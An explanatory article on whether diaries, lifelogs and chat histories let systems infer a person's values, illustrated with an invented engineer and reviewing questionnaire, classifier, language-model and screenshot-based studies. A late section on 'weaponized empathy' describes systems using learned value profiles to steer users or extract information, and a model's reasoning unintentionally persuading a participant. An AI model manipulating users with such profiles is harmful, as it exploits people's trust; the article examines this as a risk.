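# Can diaries and lifelogs reveal what a person values to a learning system?

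## What does it mean to learn a person's values from their records?

Value learning means building a system that infers what someone values from evidence, so that it can act accordingly. Diaries, chat histories and the automatic logs of phones and computers are a growing source of this evidence, because many people now produce such records with little effort. But different records of the same life can suggest different values, as they do for Hanne, an invented person.

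Hanne is 44 and designs bridges. She has two children, and a father who is recovering from a stroke. For one month she keeps three records. Most evenings she writes in a diary, almost entirely about her family, and four times she resolves there to be home by six. Her laptop logs which program is open and for how long. It records 55 hours a week of design software and work email, and shows her still working after nine on eleven evenings. Six times a day her phone prompts her to record what she is doing and how she feels, a method psychologists call experience sampling. She reports feeling best on the mornings when she swims alone, not when she is with her family or at her desk.

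Suppose an AI assistant manages her calendar, and a client offers a meeting on Thursday at half past five or on Friday at seven in the morning, when she swims. An assistant that relied on the diary would choose Friday to keep her evening free. One that relied on the experience-sampling answers would choose Thursday so she could swim. One that relied on the log would take whichever slot came first, as she nearly always does.

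Hanne can give her assistant instructions, but one such as "keep my evenings free where you can" leaves the assistant the hard part, which is deciding when it can. She gives the instruction with certain cases in mind and the assistant meets others, so it needs to know what the instruction was for and what she would give up to keep her evenings free. If it asks her every time, she is managing the calendar herself. It also can't rely on what most people want, because that goes wrong where Hanne differs from them.

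### Values, preferences, wants and enjoyment

In ordinary speech "what she values" can mean several things, and in Hanne's month they differ. Most studies in this area take their definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023, a text that dates from 2003) defines values as desirable goals that guide a person's life across situations and differ in importance. Honesty, for instance, can matter at work, in sport and with strangers. Importance is relative, because most actions serve some values and go against others. In Schwartz's example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, but require the churchgoer to give up some pleasure, independence and excitement.

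A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks one option over another. Hanne prefers the train to the car for site visits. She may care about the environment or like to work on the way. She may also just dislike driving, in which case the preference expresses no value. In Schwartz's example, someone who picks free speech as the most important goal for their country is presumably open-minded and tolerant, but an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government might pick it too.

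A want is a pull towards something at a particular moment. At eleven at night, Hanne wants to check her email once more, and she does, though she would gladly pay for software that stopped her. Enjoyment is how good an experience feels while it lasts, and she does not enjoy the late email. She does not enjoy taking her father through his speech exercises either, because they are slow and make them both cross, but she would not consider skipping them. She enjoys videos of people restoring old tractors, but they are not important to her.

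A person reflectively endorses a value if they accept it as their own after considering it with relevant information. Hanne has cared about professional standing since she was at school. If she thought hard about where that came from and what she has given up for it, she might keep it, or she might wish it had less hold on her. If she wished that, the value would still be real, because it guides what she does in many situations, but she would not endorse it. It is hard to say whether an assistant should then serve it, and more data about her working hours will not settle the question.

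### Who composes the record, and when

Hanne writes her diary hours after the events and decides what goes in. That makes it a natural place for reasons and second thoughts, which no sensor picks up. She leaves out what she has forgotten, what she would rather not write down and, less obviously, what she takes for granted. If the diary doesn't mention her work, the work may mean little to her, or an ordinary day at work may never seem worth writing about.

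With experience sampling, someone else chooses the questions and the timing, and Hanne gives short answers when her phone prompts her. Researchers can use these answers to distinguish a value trait (how important a value is to her in general) from a value state (how important it is during one activity). The answers leave out whatever happens between prompts and anything the questions don't ask about. They also leave out the moments when she ignores her phone, which are not a random sample of her day.

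Software records most of a lifelog continuously and without regard to what matters, so forgetting and embarrassment affect it little. But a lifelog doesn't include the person's reasons, and it often doesn't show what they were doing. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoLife* that motion sensors can detect that someone has sat still for a long time, but not whether they are having a meal or attending a class.

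Chat histories fall between diaries and lifelogs. Hanne writes her half of the conversation at the time and in her own words, but she does it to get something done rather than to give an account of her life.

### From Robert Shields to wearable recorders

The most thorough record anyone has kept by hand is probably that of Robert Shields, a minister and English teacher in Dayton, Washington. From 1972 until a stroke in 1997, he recorded his days in intervals of about five minutes, including his meals, prices, the weather and his bodily functions. "I don't leave anything out", he said in a 1994 radio interview that LAist carries. According to Washington State Magazine's *the constant diarist* (2025), the papers come to about 37.5 million words in 97 boxes. Shields gave them to Washington State University on condition that they stay closed until he and his wife had both died. She died in 2024,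 and Washington State University Libraries' *Preliminary Guide to the Robert Shields Papers* now lists them as open for research.

Shields hoped his diary would have psychological value as a cross-section of a mind and a life. It is an odd diary for that purpose, because he composed every word but his rule of accounting for every five minutes pushed him towards a log. The journalist Marc Fisher, quoted in Washington State Magazine, found no "apology, posturing, explanation, defense" in it, and Shields never reread it. A reader can learn that he loved pork sausages and worried about money. But the best evidence of what he valued may be that he kept the diary at all, though he told a reporter he did not know why he did. He slept in stretches of two to four hours so he could record his dreams, and he avoided trips of more than a few days because he would fall behind.

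Machines later took over the work of keeping records, though they interpreted little of the large amount they stored. From 1994 the engineer Steve Mann transmitted continuous video from a wearable camera. In the 2000s Microsoft developed SenseCam, a camera that photographed its wearer's day, and the computer scientist Gordon Bell tried to store a whole lifetime in searchable form in a project called MyLifeBits. The US defence research agency DARPA began a programme called LifeLog in 2003 and cancelled it within about a year.

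Language models have changed that. Xu and colleagues' AutoLife writes a journal from a phone's sensors without using photos or audio. Fixed rules classify movement from the readings, so that 140 or more steps a minute at two to five metres a second counts as jogging or running. One model infers the kind of place from a section of a map, and another combines time, place and movement into sentences. For example, if the phone is still in a restaurant at midday, its owner is probably having lunch. Xu and colleagues tested the system on three volunteers in Hong Kong, who also wrote reference journals by hand. With the better language models, the automatic journals scored above 0.7 on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and gives a perfect match a score of 1. The result reads like a diary, but the system fills gaps with common sense about people in general, so the journal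 would not record that Hanne ate lunch alone because she was avoiding a colleague.

Commercial products have come and gone quickly. Rewind, which appeared in 2022, recorded all the text and audio that passed through a Mac's screen and speakers and let the user search it, according to 9to5Mac's *Rewind Mac app shutting down following Meta’s acquisition of Limitless*. Its maker, Limitless, also sold a wearable recorder, the Pendant. Meta bought the company in December 2025, and Neowin's *Meta acquires AI startup Limitless, ending sales of its Pendant wearable* reported that Rewind would stop recording on 19 December. Limitless stopped selling the Pendant but promised existing owners support for "at least another year". Meta is developing its own pendant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta is developing an AI pendant*.

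Amazon, which bought the wearable maker Bee in 2025, launched two Bee recorders on 15 October 2026: the Frontier, a $74.99 wristband that also clips to clothing, and the Eclipse, a $99.99 device that attaches to the back of a phone. The Frontier went on sale at once, but Amazon gave no date for the Eclipse (Rao, *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option*, 2026). Both transcribe conversations and can then recommend what Amazon calls "personalized goals and actions" (CBS News, *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations*, 2026). Recommending goals is already a modest form of value learning, because it requires some assumption about what the person cares about. Other developers go further and build digital twins, models that answer or act as one particular person would.

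Microsoft's Recall still takes periodic snapshots of the screen on Copilot+ PCs, a class of Windows computers designed for AI. The company is also testing an unannounced app, Project Pantheon, which stores only the pages, files and recordings that a user decides to save. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, observes that this gives users more control but requires them to remember to save things. The difference also matters for value learning because, unlike an automatic snapshot, something a person chose to save is some evidence of what they thought important, as a diary entry is.

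### The Schwartz values and their questionnaire

To judge whether a system has got Hanne's values right, researchers need something to compare its answer with. Most use the scheme that Schwartz developed from 1992 onwards, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. The rows below follow that order, and the last is adjacent to the first.

| Value | What the person seeks | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
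| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, personal and social | Conservation |
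| Conformity | Not to upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The good of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The good of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence, for example, because someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help. (Tradition and conformity share one slice, with tradition on the outside.) Schwartz found this basic structure in samples from 67 nations. People rank the values very differently, but the pattern of conflicts seems to be much the same everywhere. Schwartz (2022) calls clashes such as power against universalism "near-universal". A system can therefore treat strong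 evidence for one value as weak evidence about its neighbours and opposites.

The circular arrangement of the values is better established than their division into ten. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, compare the values to the colours of a colour wheel, which run into one another. They divided the same circle into 19 values and could tell all 19 apart in data from 6,059 people in ten countries. Finer divisions can reveal differences that a broader score would hide. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the security of society strongly predicted whether people thought immigration had bad consequences, but concern for personal security did not predict it at all. The working paper *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values* argues for 15 values instead, because the usual composite scores mix different things together. Hanne's case raises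 the same problem. "Family" is not one of the ten values, so her diary entries might express benevolence, security or both.

Researchers usually measure values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people in a sentence or two each, without mentioning that its subject is values. One portrait is "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." The respondent answers "How much like you is this person?" on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The version for the European Social Survey has 21 portraits and takes about five or six minutes.

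Raw answers need a correction, because some people say "like me" to almost everything. One remedy is to subtract a respondent's average over all the portraits from their average for each value:

centred score = (mean for the value) − (mean for all 21 portraits)

If Hanne averages 5.5 on benevolence, 4.5 on achievement and 4.2 overall, subtracting her overall average gives centred scores of +1.3 and +0.3. Both values matter to her more than her values do on average, and benevolence matters more than achievement. Her centred scores for all the values make up her value profile.

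The profile is a fairly rough self-report. Israeli students filled in both the portraits and an older Schwartz questionnaire, in which people rate abstract values directly. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.67 for security, 0.60 for power, 0.50 for tradition and 0.44 for conformity, where 1 would be perfect agreement, even though the students were describing the same values in terms of the same theory. A system that matches the portraits at about 0.5 is therefore doing better than that number suggests, and one that matched them almost perfectly would be somewhat suspect.

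Schwartz also raises the worry that people may claim values they don't really hold. He replies that the scores are related to voting, purchases, choice of occupation and much else, as expected from his theory, and that studies in Finland and Israel found no link between wanting to look good and rating values as important. This is decent evidence that the questionnaire measures something real. But it concerns differences across many respondents, and any one of them could still be claiming values insincerely, so it gives a system that acts for Hanne alone only limited assurance that her answers are honest.

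### Three tests of success

Researchers most often test the system by comparing the value profile it produces from the records with the person's own answers to a values questionnaire. This is easy and gives a numerical score, but it assumes that the person's answers are correct.

Predicting choices avoids that assumption. A researcher withholds some of Hanne's decisions from the system and tests whether it can predict them. But her decisions depend on habit, tiredness, employers and train timetables as well as on her values. If she accepted 19 of the last 20 late meetings, a system can predict her next response well from that pattern without having learned why she goes.

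The remaining test is reflective endorsement, in which the system shows Hanne the values it has inferred and the evidence for them, and she considers whether she accepts them as hers. An assistant with real discretion over her life ought to pass this test. It is the hardest to run properly, because her answer may depend on which evidence she sees and how flattering the description is.

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose one system reads only Hanne's diary and ranks benevolence first among her values. Her questionnaire answers agree, but the system predicts that she will turn down late meetings, and it is nearly always wrong. Another system reads only the log. It predicts the meetings almost perfectly and ranks achievement first, but Hanne ticked "a little like me" beside the portrait of the successful woman. Neither result settles what she would endorse. After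 seeing both records, she might say that the diary is right, and that she stays late because she is afraid of losing her job while her father needs care. In that case, the system that better predicted her behavior was wrong about her values. Or she might admit that she loves the work and has been writing what a good daughter would write, in which case the system that read the diary was wrong about her values, and so was the researcher who relied on the questionnaire.

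Endorsement does not guarantee the other two either. Hanne may sincerely put her family first and still accept the meetings. A system that analysed her swims might suggest that she needs some hours when nobody depends on her. She might immediately recognise this as true and important, although she has never written it down and no portrait in the questionnaire quite describes it.

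## What can a language model infer about values from a diary or a chat history?

Hanne writes in her diary, "Dad read the whole menu out loud. Home at 7.40, missed bath time again, felt rotten." The entry seems relevant to what she values, but it doesn't name any values. A value profile consists of numbers, so a system needs a way to turn sentences into scores. Early systems counted words from a list. Later ones used classifiers, programs that learn from texts people have already labelled. The most recent have a language model read the whole record and fill in a values questionnaire as the writer would.

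### Counting words

A word list groups words into themes. For example, "parent" and "child" might belong to family, and "job" and "goal" to work. A program counts the words in a text that belong to each theme and divides each count by the total number of words. A writer who uses four empathy words in a hundred scores 4% for empathy.

*Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) drew its themes from people's own writing. The researchers asked 767 online workers to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The workers also filled in the older of Schwartz's questionnaires. A program then searched the essays for words that tend to occur together. "God", "faith" and "church" made up one theme, and "work", "hard", "best" and "job" another. The program found 16 themes in the values essays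 and 27 in the essays about the week.

Most themes in the essays correlated only weakly with the same people's questionnaire scores. People who used more religious words did score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, as Schwartz's theory would predict, but several themes, including work, had no noticeable link to any of the ten values. The essays were better than the questionnaire at predicting what people did. Word scores from the values essays correlated with 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, and questionnaire scores with only 6. Boyd and colleagues concluded that simply asking people what is important to them is more informative than the questionnaire.

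That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A link counted if it explained at least 1% of the variation between people, which is a correlation of 0.1, and there were more chances to find such a link with 16 themes than with ten values. The same person also wrote both essays for the same survey. Someone who likes writing about children will do so in an essay about values and in one about the week, whether or not children matter more to them than to other people.

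Word counts can also mislead when a text is short. One respondent, "Participant Z", wrote about treating people morally, working hard and staying positive, but Boyd and colleagues found no sign of these commitments in Z's questionnaire scores. The word count seemed to do better, because Z scored 4.76% for work against a sample average of 1.10%. However, the essay is only 84 words long, so 4.76% is four words. The work theme includes "work", "hard" and "best", and Z wrote "best" twice, once in the phrase "hoping for the best", so half of Z's work score probably comes from a word that had nothing to do with work.

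Boyd and colleagues also applied the same lists to the status updates of 130,828 Facebook users who had each written at least 200 words. Among the 1,260 who had also taken the questionnaire, its scores matched their language even less closely than in the survey. This is unsurprising, since people rarely list their values in status updates. Word scores again correlated with many more behaviour themes than questionnaire scores did, even after the researchers removed the words that the value themes and behaviour themes shared. Here, though, the evidence about both values and behaviour came from the same updates.

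Counting words works well for some things. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* compared LIWC, a standard word-counting program, with a language model's reading of the same daily texts. The two correlated at 0.79 for references to other people and 0.72 for work, but at only 0.08 for anxiety. Someone writing about a colleague will almost always use a word for one, but can be anxious for a whole page without using an anxious word. Values are more like anxiety in this respect. In Hanne's entry about the menu, a reader learns more from "again" and "rotten" than from "Dad" and "home".

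### Classifiers and the people who label their examples

To train a classifier, people read thousands of short texts and mark which values each one expresses, and the classifier is adjusted until its marks resemble theirs. It can then mark texts that nobody has read. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), which looks for values in political texts, treats the task as 19 separate yes-or-no decisions, one for each value in Schwartz's finer list. Each decision is made independently of the others, so the method doesn't use the circle.

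To profile a person, a researcher adds up the values a classifier finds in everything that person has written. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Van der Meer and colleagues did this for 19,000 Reddit users and 11.4 million comments, and found that users with less similar profiles tended to disagree more. However, a person may not hold the values found in their writing. If Hanne writes "Mum says family comes first, and I'm sick of hearing it", a classifier may well find benevolence or tradition in the sentence, even though Hanne is complaining about being told this.

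A more basic difficulty is that people disagree about which values a text expresses. Epstein and colleagues collected 5,211 posts from X users' feeds. After training and a short test, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts for all 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for equality, and nobody thought it expressed tradition. They disagreed about whether it expressed humility, since some read it as a reminder not to judge strangers too quickly.

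On average, two people's ratings of the same post had a rank correlation of only 0.20. This figure somewhat overstates the disagreement. Most values get a zero on most posts, so a difference over one value can change the whole ranking. A typical rater was 1.1 points away from the average of the others on the seven-point scale, which is still a lot when so many of the ratings are zero.

Some of the disagreement seems to come from the readers' own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. An ambitious reader might notice ambition in Hanne's diary that another reader would miss.

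Without examples, GPT-4o's agreement with individual raters was 0.17, slightly lower than the raters' agreement with one another. Epstein and colleagues raised it to 0.29 by training the model on the 600 posts that people had agreed about most, and to 0.33 by also using each rater's answers to 25 calibration questions. By then, the system predicted a person's ratings better than another person's ratings did.

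These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing roughly how high they could go. Suppose each reader's rating is a shared meaning plus independent error, and two readers' ratings correlate at *r*. A system that predicted the shared meaning perfectly would then correlate with any one reader at the square root of *r*. If *r* is 0.20, the maximum is about 0.45, so 0.29 is roughly two-thirds of the maximum. The assumption of independent error is too simple, because readers who project their own values make errors that depend on those values. Calibrating the system to each reader could help for the same reason.

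A high accuracy figure may only mean that the test was easy. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) had two language models label the main value in each of 70,649 Russian texts and kept only the 14,516 that both labelled the same way. The final test used 100 of these for each of ten values. One text, labelled self-direction, says roughly that people should study and gain knowledge by themselves. A model that does well on this test can recognise a value when two other models already agree that it is there, but few of Hanne's entries would have met that condition.

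A system's inferences also depend on whose judgement it has learned. Epstein and colleagues' personalised version predicts what a particular reader will see in somebody else's post, which may have little to do with what the post's writer cares about. The obvious person to ask about the values in a diary is the diarist.

### Answering the questionnaire for the writer

A language model can rate a text for values without any labelled examples, because its prompt can include the values' definitions. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses such a prompt to rate texts written by other models, giving each of the 19 values a score from 1 to 6. Under one of the prompt's rules, naming a value never counts as evidence for it, so a text that expresses support for benevolence gets no credit unless it recommends helping specific people. The rule would suit much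 of Hanne's diary, where "family comes first" should count for less than leaving a site meeting to take her father to his therapist. Her resolutions to be home by six are harder to rate, because they describe concrete actions that she may never have taken.

In the newer approach, the model reads the diary or chat history and answers the questionnaire as the writer would, one portrait at a time. Researchers can compare its answers with the writer's own, item by item, so they no longer need outside readers who agree.

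The current version of Schwartz's questionnaire has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values. Researchers centre the scores as they do with the 21-portrait version. Suppose Hanne fills it in, and a model that has read her diary fills it in for her:

| | Mean of the value's three items | Mean of all 57 items | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring, Hanne's answers | (6 + 5 + 6) / 3 = 5.67 | 4.30 | +1.37 |
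| Caring, model's answers | (5 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 5.00 | 3.60 | +1.40 |
| Achievement, Hanne's answers | (5 + 4 + 5) / 3 = 4.67 | 4.30 | +0.37 |
| Achievement, model's answers | (3 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.67 | 3.60 | −0.93 |

Before centring, the model seems to underrate how much Hanne cares about the people close to her. After centring, its score almost matches hers, because it gave lower answers to everything. It may have scored her low on every subject the diary never mentions. Centring doesn't correct its answers on achievement, which Hanne rates a little above her average and the model rates well below.

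### How well models judge personality

The most encouraging evidence for this approach concerns personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) studied two groups totaling more than 160 people. One group recorded whatever passed through their minds, and the other kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial language models then scored each person on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scoring was "zero-shot", meaning that the models had no scored examples to learn from.

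The models' scores agreed with people's ratings of themselves about as well as, or better than, several established measures do, including ratings by someone who knows the person, reports that people make during the day, and machine-learning models built for the purpose. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The average of the seven models' scores agreed with self-ratings better than any single model's scores did. Averaging presumably reduces errors that only some of the models make, but it can't remove errors that all seven share.

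The University of Michigan reports in *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family did, but it also notes that the study did not test the models against the judgements of friends or family. The figure for friends therefore appears to come from earlier research on other people.

Even so, the models had very little text to work with if the diaries resembled those in a later study that used the same scoring method. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* asked people to spend a minute describing the most significant event of their day: what happened, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. The average video diary contained 120 words. The study measured symptoms of mental disorder, but its prompt is also a good way to get a lot of evidence about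 a person from a short text.

Other researchers have found much weaker agreement. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five personality traits from Facebook posts, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with self-reports. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* used two years of posts and somewhat newer models, and found correlations from 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. Zhu (2025) gave four models 555 interviews, and the highest correlation with self-reported personality was 0.27. So even if people show less of themselves on Facebook, that can't be the whole explanation for the weak agreement.

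The scoring method also matters, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that zero-shot scoring, the method Wright and colleagues used, performed worst, and that customised models agreed better with self-reports. Results can also depend on the exact prompt. In *A paper-and-pencil questionnaire outperforms GPT for measuring cognitive vulnerability to depression*, Stallman and Haeffel (2025) had GPT read 930 people's explanations of bad events in their lives. Only 2 of 30 prompts produced scores that reliably predicted changes in depressive symptoms, and those scores did no better than an ordinary questionnaire. This is a counterexample to Boyd and colleagues' view that people's own words are the better evidence.

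Wright and colleagues' result makes it plausible that a few minutes of ordinary talk contain a good deal of information about the speaker, and that a language model can express it as answers to a questionnaire. It is unclear how much of this carries over to values, because a trait is how someone tends to behave and feel, while a value is what they hold important. A disorganised person may value order very highly, perhaps because they have so little of it. Hanne's "felt rotten" is fairly direct evidence of how she felt, but only indirect evidence of how she ranks her family against her work. She would show that ranking more clearly by giving one up for the other.

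Another gap is statistical, because a correlation for extraversion indicates whether a model puts a group of people in roughly the right order, from least to most extraverted. Hanne's assistant has to estimate whether her ambition matters more to her than her evenings at home, rather than whether she is more ambitious than other engineers. A system could rank people well on every value and still get the order of one person's values wrong.

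### A month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) directly tested whether a language model can infer people's values from their chat history. They asked 20 people in their twenties, from 15 cultural backgrounds, to chat with a bot named Day, which ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed Day to talk like a good friend and left values out of its instructions. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days, about work, games, dinner and sometimes much more private matters. They also filled in the 57-portrait questionnaire. A language model then used each participant's chat history to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf, giving a reason for every answer.

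The model gave exactly the participant's answer 30.1% of the time and came within one point of it 63.6% of the time. The rank correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, which Yun and colleagues call moderate agreement. The percentages are less impressive than they may sound, because two sets of random answers on a six-point scale would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. The correlation may also partly reflect values that most people share. A model that gave everybody the same profile, with care for friends and family near the top and power over others near the bottom, would probably still achieve a correlation well above zero.

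The results for single values show that the percentages can be misleading. In the table below, weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
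| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

On self-direction of thought, the model came within a point three times out of four, but its kappa was practically zero. This can happen when nearly everyone says they value thinking for themselves. A model that answers "like me" for all of them will rarely be far off, even without learning who values it more. The low kappa was also partly due to the participants' own answers to the three portraits for this value, which barely agreed with one another and left the model little to match. On humility, the percentages were lower but the kappa was the highest of all, so the model could tell people apart on that value.

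The model overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this bias from its training data, but the conversations may also have contributed. Of the 2,207 topics the researchers' software extracted from them, only 6.3% concerned culture, while 23.4% concerned other people and 22.0% lifestyle. Young adults make many small choices while chatting with a friendly bot but don't often mention family customs, so someone who strongly values tradition might have had no occasion to bring it up.

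### Reading too much into what people say

Participants complained that the model had overfitted, meaning that it treated the things they happened to talk about as typical of them in general. One said that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would be all about her job. Another had told Day about a cheap but good kebab. The model took this as evidence that he did not care about being wealthy and answered 2 where he had answered 5. He found the connection "super forced".

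The model also gave low ratings to values that people hadn't mentioned directly. One man rated the security of his country at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because he had never mentioned it. Another had talked about meditation and expected the model to infer that he cared about nature. He rated nature at 6, but the model gave it a 2. Hanne's diary could lead to the same mistake about her work. A careful system would distinguish between evidence that a person doesn't value something and a lack of evidence either way, but the questionnaire has no option for the latter.

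The model also misinterpreted strong language. One woman had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. The model inferred that avoiding shame was extremely important to her and answered 6, with a stated confidence of 95%. She had answered 3, explaining that she didn't much care what other people thought of her. The model confused her embarrassment about herself with concern for her standing with others, which is what the value covers. Diaries are full of sentences like hers, so this confusion could be common.

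Some of the disagreements were the participants' mistakes. One realised that she had misread several portraits, and another said that she tended to choose answers near the middle, which she attributed to being Korean. One man thought he had inadvertently revealed in the chats a wish to be rich that he had persuaded himself not to admit on the questionnaire. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one from their own answers and five preferred the model's. These preferences are weak evidence of accuracy, but they are a reason not to count every mismatch as the model's error.

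### Answering as the person would

Yun and colleagues also tested whether a model could answer questions as a participant would. The model answered five questions in four ways, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it was "like me", without knowing how it was produced. Each participant had written three of the questions, as things they would ask a potential friend. On these three, answers based on the chat history averaged 4.83, compared with 2.27 for answers designed to express the opposite of the participant's views.

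That gap is wide, but answers based on the opposite of a person's values are easy to beat. Answers based on random values averaged 3.70, and one participant noted that they were general enough to suit anybody. Answers based only on the participant's 19 questionnaire scores averaged 4.62, so a month of conversation added just 0.21 points. On a question about wealth and the duties of the rich, the questionnaire-based answers scored very slightly higher.

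Some of the chat history's advantage probably came from style. The chat-based answers mentioned national parks and a fear of heights, and they copied people's habit of starting sentences with "hmm". Yun and colleagues acknowledge that "like me" mixes what a person thinks with how they say it. A system could write Hanne's emails in a voice her colleagues would recognise and still agree to the wrong meetings. It would also have learned the voice and values she shows a chatbot, which may differ from those she shows her father.

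### Weaponized empathy

By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues see this as both an achievement and a danger, and warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system's responses sound caring and understanding but are used to steer the user or extract information. An assistant that has learned how much Hanne's father matters to her can keep her schedule clear for his appointments, but a company with the same profile can mention him on evenings when she feels guilty to sell her a course of speech exercises.

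Some people are also very good at influencing others like this, but Yun and colleagues argue that we have long practice at detecting human motives such as status, money and affection, while a chatbot's aims are much harder to make out from text on a screen. A chatbot also has no reputation or friendship to lose. Nobody tried to manipulate the participants in this study, so it doesn't measure how well such manipulation would work. However, the model did slightly persuade one participant without anyone planning it. He had rated his country's security at 5, and the model had given it a 2 on the grounds that he didn't really think about it. When he read that reason, he began to agree with it.

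The system's reasoning was what changed his mind, which is a problem for the usual remedy of showing people the reasoning so that they can check it. Yun and colleagues recommend making explanations less smooth by giving reasons against the inference as well as for it, stating how uncertain it is, and quoting the messages it relies on. In his case there were no messages to quote, and an honest explanation would have had to include that fact.

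## What can a system infer about motives from a log of what someone did?

On one of Hanne's late evenings, her laptop log shows the design software open until 9.40, eleven minutes on a news site, the design software again, and an email to a client at 10.15. She may have stayed on because the client was in trouble, because she was enjoying the problem, or because she didn't want to go home yet. The log is consistent with all three reasons. She might have given the reason in a diary, but a system that has only the log must infer it. Two groups based mainly at Stanford University have built systems that try to do this.

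### From screenshots to statements about a person

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a General User Model (GUM), a growing list of plain-English statements about one person. A program takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the user is doing, and the system stores these descriptions as observations. A language model then explains what an observation might mean about the user, turns the explanation into a short statement, called a proposition, and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1.

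Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears on the user's screen. The system assigns a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited to a wedding, because the invitation is visible, and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because nothing on the screen mentions one.

The system compares each new proposition with the ones it already has. It searches the list for similar wording, and a language model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated. The model then rewrites the related propositions to fit the old and new evidence together, and raises or lowers their confidence. Older propositions count for less in the search:

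adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−2 × decay rate × age in days)

After five days, a proposition with a decay rate of 0.1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one with a rate of 0.6 keeps about 0.2%. A passing task should therefore drop out of use quickly, while a lasting fact stays. But the language model also sets the decay rate, so how long a motive lasts is also a guess.

In one example, Shaikh's own screen alternated between a draft paper and a video about making ice cream. The model's explanation was that the user appeared distracted, and it generated the proposition that he periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 0.6. After he sent a colleague some recipes during a meeting, the system generated another proposition, also at 0.6. It then combined the two into the proposition that he is "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 1.0.

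Shaikh confirms that this is true, though the screenshots would have looked the same if he had been taking a planned break. The second observation was good evidence that he often looks at recipes and much weaker evidence that they distract him, but the confidence score covers the whole sentence.

### How far to trust the statements

Shaikh and colleagues first tested the system on email. Eighteen people each gave it their last 200 emails, then checked a sample of its propositions and marked 76% as right. Simpler versions, which could not search for related propositions, did almost as well, at 73% and 74%. When participants compared the versions directly, the full system won 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the simpler ones. Five other people then let the system watch their screens for five days, and they marked 79% of its propositions as right.

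Many of these propositions were easy. One stated that a participant worked for a certain company, and the participant said, "What's so special about this? It's just me." Others came closer to motives and values, such as that the same participant was unhappy with their job, or that another put communicating with their advisor ahead of communicating with other people. Participants marked those as right too. But the 79% includes both kinds, so it doesn't measure how well the system infers motives.

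The confidence scores could help if they showed which propositions to trust. Shaikh and colleagues checked them with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on email and 0.28 on screens, and the researchers call it well calibrated.

That seems generous. The system would have scored 0.18 if it had given every email proposition a confidence of 0.76. Giving every screen proposition a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than it did. Most of the error came from giving true propositions low confidence, which Shaikh and colleagues reasonably prefer to the opposite mistake. Every email proposition with full confidence was right, but the uncomfortably perceptive propositions often had low confidence. An assistant that acted only on high-confidence propositions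 would therefore tend to use facts such as Hanne's employer and ignore what it had inferred about why she stays late.

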